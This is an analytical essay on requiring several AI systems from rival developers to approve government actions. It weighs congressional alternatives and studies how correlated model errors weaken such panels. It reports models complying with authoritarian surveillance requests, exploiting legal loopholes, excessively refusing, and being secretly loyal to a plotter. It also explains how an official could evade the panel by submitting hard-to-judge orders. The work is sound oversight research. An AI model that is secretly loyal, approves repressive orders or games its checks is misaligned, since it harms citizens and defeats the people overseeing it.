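Critics of private vetoes have proposed alternatives. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes that Congress approve the government's riskiest AI systems before the executive may use them, much as the Senate confirms senior officials. The Senate confirms only senior officials because it has no time to examine everyone else. But O'Keefe argues that an AI system that does most of a department's work matters at least as much as the department's head.

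Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home, and ban AI from all of them by default, with exemptions for narrow systems and for testing. A president who wanted an exception would send Congress a description of one particular system, including its guardrails, its test results, the people allowed to operate it and the changes engineers could later make. After negotiations, Congress would pass an ordinary law permitting only that system. Officials who wilfully broke the ban, and companies that wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. Congress would judge the proposals with help from a research office that it alone controlled, which would have separate staff for the majority and the minority.

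There are precedents for legislative control of the military. The Posse Comitatus Act bars the regular military from domestic law enforcement unless Congress or the Constitution expressly allows it. Early Congresses legislated in far more detail than modern ones, setting the exact number of troops and even their daily rations.

Elected bodies would guard against some abuses better than a panel of AI systems. O'Keefe imagines a system that combines purchased data, camera footage and mortgage applications, and finds thousands of crimes that nobody had noticed. A malicious government could use it to prosecute its opponents and ignore its friends. Each prosecution would be lawful on its own, because the accused did commit the crime, so a panel that checks the legality of each case would approve them all. Legislators who examine the whole system in advance can see the danger and demand regular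 reports on whom it selects.

The panel has the advantage with the drones and ground robots sent against protesters, because it examines the particular order, while Congress approves a type of machine. Congress might have approved the machines two years earlier for use against armed rebellion, and legislators would get no vote on the president's claim that the protest is one. Courts could still intervene, but O'Keefe and colleagues warn that AI may let the executive act too quickly for a judge to stop it, which would leave injured citizens to seek compensation afterwards.

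Speed matters more for some actions than for others. Moving hundreds of robots into a city takes hours, which gives a judge on night duty time to read a file. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the possibility of government AI that automatically obeys court orders, so that a judge's ruling would take effect at once. A human judge could then do the panel's job for the use of force, with better democratic credentials. No judge could review thousands of searches a minute, so the case for an AI panel is stronger for a surveillance system that runs that many, provided that the panel's members also look at the overall pattern of the searches.

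Supporters of a panel also say that legislatures are too slow to make rules for AI. Goodwin and Salem want Congress to act, but concede that it will be nearly impossible for Congress to foresee problems and legislate quickly. Forethought adds that legislatures often lack access to the relevant government activities, many of which are secret, and lack the capacity to oversee them. O'Keefe accepts that Congress is unpopular and gridlocked, and that legislators' ambition has not checked the president's in the way Madison and the other framers imagined. He still thinks automating government would end in disaster without more oversight from Congress.

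He has a better answer in the default ban. If Congress does nothing, the AI systems stay out of use, so gridlock becomes dangerous only after an approval, when a president who likes the system can veto any bill to withdraw it. Approvals that expire after a few years would deal with this, and O'Keefe suggests such expiry dates for particularly risky systems. Passing legislation may also be easier than it looks. According to Forethought, Congress has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year, and members can attach provisions to them more easily than they can pass a separate law.

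A panel's approval could be one of the conditions. Congress might allow armed robots in American cities only if three independent models approved each deployment. Elected representatives would then have chosen the panel and decided what question to put to it. They would still disagree with the panel's strongest supporters about whether a refusal should be final.

### AI that follows the law

Another alternative, proposed by O'Keefe and several co-authors in 2025, is to build lawfulness into the AI that carries out the order. LawAI, the institute where O'Keefe directs research, defines *law-following AI* in the proceedings of a 2025 workshop as AI agents designed to refuse illegal orders and illegal methods. The accompanying policy would require this design in certain settings. If it worked, each robot sent into the city would refuse illegal orders itself, and no outside company would need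 to approve them.

O'Keefe now admits that clever AI systems will be good at finding loopholes in the law, and that a law-following system cannot object to a loophole because using it is legal by definition. This is partly why he wants Congress to look at each system as a whole. Legislators can judge a model's character much as they judge a nominee's, even though they could never define good character in a statute.

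It also matters whose reading of the law the system follows. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch on what the law permits, so a system that deferred to it would be following the president's own lawyers. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the office needs reform to stop biased opinions from enabling harmful uses of AI.

The panel has the same problems, since its members are also law-following systems and would approve a lawful abuse just as readily. But its three models run on other computers, so they can still refuse if someone tampers with the robots' training. A government could sensibly have both the panel and law-following robots. Making the robots law-following is the less controversial step because it gives no company a vote.

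### AI as a power to be checked

The panel uses AI systems to check officials, whereas *The Digital Gorilla* calls for checks on AI itself. It treats the people, the state, businesses and AI as society's four actors. An AI system counts as an actor when others have to arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. The agreement rule would deliberately give the systems on a panel all three features.

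In the paper's scheme, each actor can restrain the others. The state can restrain AI with laws, bans and kill switches, and people can refuse to adopt it. The examples of AI restraining the state, such as outpacing regulation and undermining legitimacy with misinformation, are all unwelcome, and none resembles a lawful veto. The paper's suggested safeguards include a compulsory human override wherever the stakes are high, a right for local communities to refuse AI systems, and oversight bodies with the power to demand documents.

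The local veto would help the protesters in the example. If the city could refuse to have armed AI systems on its streets, its elected council would provide the same check as the panel and would answer to the residents. But a council that sided with a mob could also keep out the machines sent to protect the mob's victims. The risk is real, because American states have a history of resisting federal protection of civil rights.

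The two designs conflict over the emergency override. The human who can overrule the panel in an emergency may be the official it is meant to restrain. The paper's answer would be to spread authority so that nobody has the final say everywhere, but it does not say who should hold the override when the president gives the order. Treating AI systems as one actor also obscures the possibility on which the panel depends, that one developer's model might refuse what a rival's approves. The paper accepts that there are many different AI systems and leaves open whether they will use their power in similar ways.

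### Dahl's doubts about formal checks

In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that Madison relied too much on the structure of government to restrain people in power. People also restrain themselves, through conscience and attitudes they learn from their society, and where there are many independent groups, none can easily rule alone. Dahl concluded that these social conditions matter more than constitutional ones. Britain has stayed free although its Parliament can change any law by a simple majority, while several Latin American republics copied the American separation of powers and still fell to dictators.

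If Dahl is right, a lock that needs three digital signatures will last only in a country where officials would be ashamed or afraid to remove it. In such a country, the president would be less likely to send armed robots against protesters even without the lock.

Supporters of the panel can accept most of this and reply that automation removes the soldiers and clerks whose consciences Dahl had in mind, so a formal check may have to do more. But the panel would replace only part of what those people did. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up, and they expect government AI systems to keep secrets by default. A panel could refuse an order without the public ever hearing of it, unless the law required publication.

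Goodwin and Salem would rather keep human staff. They want a stronger career civil service that can warn Congress early, and they note that a civil servant's disclosure set off the investigation into military aid withheld from Ukraine during Donald Trump's first term. This remedy is closer to Dahl's view than a panel is, and it raises no problem of private power. But governments would have to keep paying people to do jobs that software could do more cheaply, and keep enough of them in positions where a refusal would still stop an action.

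## The case that rival systems would fail together

An agreement rule is worthwhile only if the second and third systems would refuse some of the orders that the first wrongly approves. Sceptics doubt they would, because models from different companies can still have learned from much the same text by much the same methods, and so may well wrongly approve the same orders. This would be a *shared-cause failure*, in which several systems fail at once because of something they have in common. If most false approvals were of this kind, the government would be paying for three systems and getting little more protection than one provides.

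### Algorithmic monoculture

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one pathogen can destroy the whole crop if every field has the same variety. In the LessWrong essay *AI in Government*, prue (2025) applies it to the state. Leading models cost so much to train that only a few companies can build them, and those companies use variants of one architecture (the transformer), overlapping collections of internet text and increasingly similar tuning methods. A blind spot from any of these sources could appear in every model a government buys. prue imagines several governments whose AI systems all mistake minor military drills for preparations for war. Officials don't question the advice because it is uniform. prue admits the scenario is somewhat absurd, but the officials' reaction is plausible. Three approvals look like strong evidence that an order is lawful, even if all three systems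 have made the same mistake.

The real-life faults that prue cites, though, are evidence against rival systems failing together. OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively agreeable after the company changed how it rewarded the model in training. xAI's Grok inserted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations on other subjects. Each fault affected only one developer's model, so the other two models on a panel of three would not have had it. The essay proposes a remedy fairly close to a panel, in which governments would compare the outputs of several different models before critical decisions and a human would remain accountable.

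Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, study a purer case, in which the decision-makers use the same algorithm. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluators or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked available candidate. If both use the vendor's ranking, the second firm relies on a list whose mistakes have already affected the first choice. Its own evaluators would have judged the remaining candidates independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators and that each firm prefers to use regardless of what the other does, yet the two firms make worse hires overall when both use it than when both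 use their own evaluators.

A developer that adopts the best available data and training methods makes its own model more accurate, and it has no commercial reason to avoid them for the panel's sake. If every developer does this, the models become more alike, and the panel could end up worse even though each model has improved.

Monoculture may do only modest harm in ordinary markets. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But that result concerns the total value of many hires, and a state that wrongly sends armed robots against protesters can't make up for it by handling later orders well.

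### How shared errors change the odds

Suppose each of the three systems wrongly approves 10 per cent of the improper orders it receives. If their errors are independent, the probability that all three approve the same improper order is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

Reliability engineers are wary of this kind of multiplication. Many instead use the *beta-factor model*, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from shared causes and affect every component at once, while the rest affect each component separately. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* also describes β as the probability that, when a component fails, the failure is a shared one.

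With β at 30 per cent, each system's 10 per cent false approval rate consists of 3 percentage points of shared errors and 7 of separate errors. All three systems approve an improper order when a shared error occurs, which is 3 per cent of the time. Separate errors by all three at once add only 0.07 × 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.03 per cent. The total is about 3 per cent, thirty times the figure for independent errors. Adding systems hardly helps, because the shared errors affect the new systems too. The false approval rate is 3.0002 per cent for a panel of five and doesn't fall below 3 per cent even for a panel of fifty.

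For hardware, 30 per cent would be a very high value. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a checklist that gives it only to equipment with the worst possible score on every item, and an international safety standard uses values between 0.5 and 10 per cent. But even a β of 5 per cent gives the panel a false approval rate of about 0.6 per cent, nearly six times the independent figure. Engineers designed these checklists for equipment such as sensors and valves, so the value for language models has to come from comparing the mistakes that actual models make.

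The beta-factor model is crude because a shared cause may affect only two of the three systems. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a more detailed model that estimates separately how often two, three or more components fail together. According to the NRC's handbook for its analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the beta-factor model may still be useful when data are scarce. If half of each system's shared errors affected only one of the other two systems, the panel's false approval rate would fall from 3 per cent to about 1.7 per cent.

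A footnote in the same handbook says that a different manufacturer does not necessarily mean a different design. Even systems with different designs may fail together. In 1998, the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant, although the two kinds could do the same job. Three otherwise different AI models might similarly share a flaw if they were trained on the same flawed data.

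Under substitution, an official needs approval from only one of the three systems. If their errors are independent, all three refuse 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, of the time, so the official succeeds about 27 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent with a single system. Shared errors lower the official's success rate to about 22 per cent, because systems that make the same mistakes give the official fewer different mistakes to exploit. Buying from more varied suppliers therefore strengthens an agreement rule but helps an abusive official under substitution.

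### The cost in blocked orders

False refusals become more common as a panel grows, as do abused vetoes. If each system independently refuses 5 per cent of proper orders, a panel of three blocks about 14 per cent of them (1 − 0.95³), and a panel of five blocks about 23 per cent.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analyse the same trade-off in organisations that decide which projects to accept. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it in turn. In a *polyarchy*, one approval is enough, and a project that one unit rejects goes to another. The agreement rule is like a hierarchy in that every member must approve an order, though the members vote simultaneously. Substitution is a polyarchy, because an official can take an order to the next supplier if one refuses it.

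Between the two are committees of n members that require k approvals. If each member approves a project with probability p, independently of the others, the committee approves it with probability

P = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. A higher k makes the committee less likely to approve bad projects, but also less likely to approve good ones.

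Requiring two approvals out of three is a compromise between the other two rules. The table compares all three, assuming that each system approves 10 per cent of improper orders and refuses 5 per cent of proper ones. The columns marked "shared" also assume that 30 per cent of each kind of error is common to all three systems.

| Approvals needed | False approvals, independent | False approvals, shared | False refusals, independent | False refusals, shared |
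|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three (agreement rule) | 0.1% | 3.0% | 14.3% | 11.5% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Any one (substitution) | 27.1% | 22.0% | 0.01% | 1.5% |

If the systems' errors are independent, a majority rule lets through 28 times as many improper orders as the agreement rule. If the systems share errors, it lets through less than 1.5 times as many, because an error that all three systems make gets past both rules. Rausand and Lundteigen make the same point about safety equipment. In the beta-factor model, shared failures contribute the same amount whatever the voting rule. The agreement rule still blocks about six times as many proper orders as the majority rule, so the case for requiring all the systems to agree is weaker the more alike they are.

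The value of unanimity also depends on the orders that the panel receives. Sah and Stiglitz show that a committee should require more approvals when more of the proposals before it are bad or when the bad ones do more harm. In the example with independent errors, requiring a third approval prevents 2.7 false approvals for every hundred improper orders and adds about 13.5 false refusals for every hundred proper ones. If one order in ten is improper, the third approval is worthwhile only if a false approval does more than about 45 times as much harm as a false refusal. With shared errors, the threshold rises to about 65 times.

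Those thresholds are high, but the harm from wrongly approving an order to send armed robots against a parliament could easily exceed them, especially if human police can take over when the panel wrongly refuses. They would be harder to meet for a database search that might prevent a bombing. Larger panels also weaken the case for unanimity. Sah and Stiglitz find that the best number of approvals to require rises with the size of the committee, but by less than one for each new member.

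Developers could instead make each system more lenient and rely on the others to catch its mistakes. Suppose each system wrongly refused only 1 per cent of proper orders but wrongly approved 20 per cent of improper ones. If their errors were independent, the panel would block about 3 per cent of proper orders and approve 0.8 per cent of improper ones. But if all the systems shared 30 per cent of their false approvals, the panel would approve more than 6 per cent of improper orders.

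### An experiment with 27 programs

Software engineers met this problem decades ago in *N-version programming*, in which programmers separately write several versions of a program and the versions vote on the answer. The method was expected to be very reliable because separately written programs were assumed to fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using a decision similar to one a panel would make. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. All used the same specification, which the researchers had revised after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities, and every program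 had to pass 200 test cases.

Most of the programs were very reliable. In a million simulated cases, six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 per cent. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. In two cases, eight failed together. Drawing the programs from two universities didn't prevent this, since the common faults the researchers had analysed all involved programs from both.

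Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but can fail when a computer works with limited precision. At least two programmers overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem might be harder than others, so that even programmers working independently make mistakes in the same places.

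Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students objected to the experiment. They said the programmers had followed no prescribed method, 200 acceptance tests were too few, and a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that programs can fail on the same case because of faults that look unrelated, so counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently. They found no sign that the UCLA experiment had tested for independence. A NASA study of 20 programs did test for it, and a group that included one of the critics reached the same conclusion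 as Knight and Leveson.

Another objection was that two programs can fail on the same case but give different wrong answers, which a vote would expose. A panel lacks this protection because its members only approve or refuse, so any two wrong approvals are identical. But the experiment may overstate the problem for a panel. Knight and Leveson recorded a failure if any of 241 results was wrong, and only one was the launch decision, so programs that failed together could still have made the right launch decision.

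Voting still cut the average failure rate from about one in 1,400 cases for a single program to about one in 25,000 for a group of three. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that in every controlled experiment they knew of, systems with several versions were more reliable on average than single versions. Some groups of three did worse than some single programs, because two bad programs can outvote a good one. Under a rule that requires every system to agree, adding a system can't increase false approvals, because it can only add refusals.

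Cost was the other obstacle to N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with it again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. If one model writes all the versions, there is even less reason to expect their mistakes to be independent.

### Why separate work produces the same mistakes

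Littlewood and colleagues explain the result with a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. Its central idea is the *difficulty* of an input x, written θ(x), which is the probability that a randomly chosen program will fail on it. For two programs that different teams write independently,

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If failures were independent, the programs would fail together at a rate equal to the squared average. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. When difficulty varies, programs therefore fail together more often than independence implies, even if the teams had no influence on each other.

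A panel of three systems can fail together in the same way, even if their errors on any given order are independent. Suppose four in five improper orders are so crude that no system ever approves them, while the fifth is so well drafted that each system has an even chance of approving it. Each system then approves 10 per cent of improper orders. All three approve 2.5 per cent (1/5 × 1/8), which is 25 times the 0.1 per cent obtained by multiplying their individual rates. Adding another system still helps, unlike in the beta-factor model, but it only halves the rate instead of cutting it to a tenth.

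Officials choose which orders to submit, so one who learned which were hard to judge could submit only those. The panel would then approve one in eight of them. A test-set average would not reveal this, because a system's reliability depends on the cases it receives.

Testing the panel would be slow in any case. By Littlewood and colleagues' figures, it would have to refuse about 4,600 realistic improper orders without a failure before testers could be 99 per cent confident that its failure rate was no higher than 0.1 per cent. They might have to start again whenever a developer replaced a model. Life-critical software requires far lower failure rates, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at those rates.

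### Making the systems different on purpose

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods. An input that is hard for programs built with method A may be easy for programs built with method B. If θA and θB are the difficulties under the two methods, then

P(both fail) = (average of θA × average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB.

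The covariance is negative when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose only loopholes fool the system that reads the law literally, and only false reports fool the one that predicts court rulings. If no order fooled both, they would never wrongly approve the same order, even if each wrongly approved orders 10 per cent of the time. An official could try to fool both by submitting an order that combined a loophole with false reports.

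Littlewood and colleagues think the possibility of systems failing together less often than if their failures were independent may be little more than a "mathematical curiosity", and they see no way to justify assuming it in a real project. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment. They found a negative one in another data set, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. A weaker but more useful result is that, if the methods are equally reliable, deliberate differences should on average reduce joint failures more than differences left to chance.

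Littlewood and Miller's clearest conclusions are about systems that fail only if every version fails, such as a reactor with two safety programs, either of which can shut it down. A panel whose members can each block an order has the same structure. If five versions of such a system must be built using three methods, then, all else being equal, splitting them two, two and one is better than three, one and one. There seems to be no such simple rule for two-out-of-three votes, and deliberately diversifying the versions can even make the vote less reliable. This is an argument for requiring unanimity rather than a majority, but only if the systems really differ.

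Diversity also has drawbacks. A second method may produce different mistakes, but so many more of them that the pair does worse than two systems built with the better method. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 airliner because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. The panel's developers would face a similar choice. If they talked to each other, they might notice that the statute was badly drafted, but they might also copy each other's interpretations.

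### When one supplier is corrupt

Shared errors matter less if the danger is a secret loyalty, because a plotter inside one company ordinarily has no access to its rivals' training, even if all the developers used the same flawed data.

If one of the three systems approves whatever the plotter wants, the plotter always succeeds under substitution. Under the agreement rule, the plotter also needs both honest systems to approve. If each gives a false approval 10 per cent of the time, both do so in 1 per cent of cases when their errors are independent and in about 3.5 per cent when 30 per cent of their errors are shared. Even if the two honest systems were identical, the panel would still stop nine out of ten orders that the corrupt system would have approved on its own. Littlewood and colleagues describe diversity in software as insurance against a single version that turns out to be unusually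 unreliable, and a secretly loyal model is an extreme case of such a version.

A majority rule gives up much of this protection. The plotter already controls one vote and needs only one more. An honest system provides that vote by mistake 19 per cent of the time if errors are independent, and about 16 per cent if they are shared. In return, a majority rule removes the corrupt supplier's veto. The two honest systems can outvote the supplier whenever both approve, so it blocks only about 10 per cent of proper orders.

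All of this assumes that only one company's model is corrupted. An intruder might tamper with training at two developers, or one company's model might pick up a loyalty from another's by training on text it generated. The plotter would then control two votes. A majority rule would offer no protection, and the agreement rule would depend on the one uncorrupted system, which gives a false approval one time in ten.

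## Do models from different developers make the same mistakes?

Since 2025, researchers have measured how often hundreds of language models make the same mistakes. Most of the tests use exam questions, and they show a lot of overlap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest comparisons and uses three sets of data. The first contains 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, taken from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. The second contains 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions, taken from Stanford University's Helm leaderboard. For the third, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and a quarter of the ratings were compared with ratings the researchers made themselves.

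Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. The researchers therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, random guesses among them would match a third of the time, but the average pair of models matched 60 per cent of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, random guesses would match about 13 per cent of the time, and the average pair matched 42 per cent of the time.

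Random guessing is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline. It compares how often each pair of models gives the same wrong answer with how often the wrong answers of all the other models match on the same question.

Having the same developer raised the rate of matching mistakes by only 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 points on Helm, and had no clear effect on the résumé ratings. More accurate models' mistakes matched more often, even when the models came from different companies. The researchers estimate that on Helm, the mistakes of two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average match about 13 points more often than those of two average models. This matters because a government choosing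 a panel would want accurate systems and would rely on using different companies to make them independent.

These percentages don't carry over directly to a panel, where any two wrong approvals match. What matters there is how often the systems are wrong about the same order. A measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) comes closer to this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, define it as

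CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. Take two independent models that each answer 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly. Both will be right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they will agree on 82 per cent, which gives a CAPA of 0. If they agreed on 91 per cent, it would be 0.5. The full measure also takes account of how much probability each model gives to each option.

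Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and, within each group, compared only models from different developers. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups.

They also had nine models mark other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. The markers favoured models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67 per cent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test. If the president's staff used a model that resembles all three panel members to write the case for an order, all three might judge it more leniently.

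Unlike exam questions, which have one right answer, many of a panel's decisions would require judgement. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 requests with no right answer and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They scored how close the answers were in meaning, using software that converts text into numbers. Answers from different models were 71 to 82 per cent similar on average. Asked to describe some phone cases, a DeepSeek model and an OpenAI model both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

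The similarity scores overstate how much the models converge. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that two answers to the same request share a topic and format, which raises their score even if their ideas differ. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of such pairs with different ideas still scored above 0.8, the original study's threshold for convergence. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but neither team collected human answers for comparison. The critics' own data are also fairly uniform, with 80.5 per cent of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models comparing it to a river. However, inventing a metaphor is very different from deciding whether reports from a city describe a rebellion.

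### How many votes a mixed panel is worth

Several studies from 2026 express the overlap as an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Three models with unrelated errors are worth three votes, and three with identical errors are worth one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In the main test, the models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding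 more models could not raise the total above 2.6.

All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, which is the kind of unanimity an agreement rule relies on, and 9.1 per cent of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the models had erred independently, about 0.02 per cent would have been wrong.

People often disagreed about these sentences, so a "wrong" answer was sometimes a minority view. But the models did little better on the easy pairs, where at least 80 of the 100 people had chosen the same label. The nine models were worth 2.7 votes on those pairs. Kohli also simulated human panels by drawing ten of the people's labels for each pair, and these panels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. Having the models reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

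*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models in almost exactly the kind of panel the proposal envisages. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses to a request. On 400 general cases, they were right 92 per cent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. On 300 cases about safety, their accuracy fell to 71 per cent and the correlation was 0.60. In both tests, the three models together were worth about 1.4 independent votes.

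The correlation between systems' errors sets upper and lower limits on a panel's rate of false approvals, which the effective number of votes doesn't directly give. Suppose again that each system wrongly approves 10 per cent of improper orders, but that the errors of any two systems have a correlation of 0.56. When one system wrongly approves an order, a given second system does so about 60 per cent of the time. All three would approve between 2 and 6 per cent of improper orders, compared with 0.1 per cent if their errors were independent. A single system would wrongly approve between 1.7 and 5 times as many orders as the panel.

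The range is wide because correlations between pairs don't determine how often three systems fail together. Chen (2026) proves this in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and shows that it matters in practice. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong (5.2 per cent). A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted just over 2 per cent. Seventeen is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a universal failure. Even so, it is safest for anyone evaluating a panel to count the orders that all its members get wrong.

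Studies differ on how much it helps to use models from different developers. In *SynthAVE* (2026), where models checked labels on products for sale online, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 between models of different families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, with Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini the most similar. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among the leading models, whose errors were about as similar across companies as among three versions of Gemini.

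Mixing strong and weak models had a larger effect. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six leading ones, the effective number of votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models chose the better response only 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Random guesses would also be independent of the other models' votes, so independence alone does not qualify a model to hold a veto.

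### Where the similarity might come from

The models' mistakes overlap partly because some questions are hard for everyone, as some were for the student programmers who separately wrote missile-launch software. Kohli estimated how much this explains by sorting the sentence pairs by how much people disagreed about them. Difficulty explained 7 to 14 per cent of the main panel's shortfall compared with a panel whose models err independently, and no more than about a third in any of the three collections of sentences. Human disagreement may be a poor measure of what models find hard, but something besides difficulty probably contributes to the overlap.

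**Overlapping web data** is the usual explanation for shared mistakes. Jiang and colleagues suggest "shared data pipelines" as one possible cause of the similar answers, but note that companies keep their training details secret. A direct test would train otherwise identical models, some on overlapping text and some on separate text, and compare their mistakes. None of these studies ran such a test, so the explanation remains an inference.

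Models may also become alike by training on other models' outputs, whether developers do this deliberately or accidentally collect AI-written text from the web. Jiang and colleagues also mention this possibility without testing it. Goel and colleagues left out pairs from the same developer, partly to keep copied models from distorting their results, but that doesn't rule out copying between companies. In the Helm data, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them, but the result is hard to explain without some hidden connection. A government that selects suppliers by name could choose two such models without realising it.

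**Shared data contractors** could have a similar effect. A firm that supplies human-written examples and ratings to several developers could pass the same instructions and rater habits into rival models. This is plausible, but the studies don't measure it.

Researchers have tested the role of **similar methods** most thoroughly. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a basic design raised the rate of matching mistakes by 7.6 points, slightly more than sharing a developer. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that the later stages of training contribute to the similarity. They also looked at models built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, and concluded that a different architecture may not be enough to make mistakes more varied.

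Hossain and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect of later training. They trained three small models with a common reinforcement-learning method and compared errors before and after. The correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. They used only about 200 examples and 100 training steps, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the far longer training that a leading model receives.

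**Published behaviour rules** might make models behave alike in the cases that matter most to a panel. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI, like Anthropic, has rules about power, which are meant to stop its models from eroding civic participation. Similar rules should lead to the same correct refusals, which a panel needs, but an abuse that neither company foresaw could get past both companies' models. Safety training might also teach several models the same excessive respect for authority. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users get around rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Models with that habit might all approve an unlawful decree written in proper legal form. Nobody has yet tested whether similar rules lead models to wrongly approve the same actions.

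### Where rival models disagree

The strongest contrary evidence comes from tests in which models could refuse. In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* gave five developers' models 138 scenarios based on authoritarian methods, including requests to build a mass surveillance system and to track down a company's critics. When Hall made the requests openly, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT resisted all of them, Google's Gemini resisted most, xAI's Grok complied with half, and DeepSeek's model complied with nearly 80 per cent. A panel that included Claude or GPT would have blocked every open request. Under substitution, an official refused by those two could have got DeepSeek's model to comply with most of the requests.

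The differences almost disappeared when Hall asked the models to make small changes to software whose code plainly showed a repressive purpose, and all five complied nearly every time. GPT, for example, fixed a bug in a database for scoring citizens without questioning its purpose. But Hall didn't ask the models whether the software was lawful. A panel would be asked that directly, and might notice problems the models missed while editing code. Inputs crafted to mislead one model also often mislead others.

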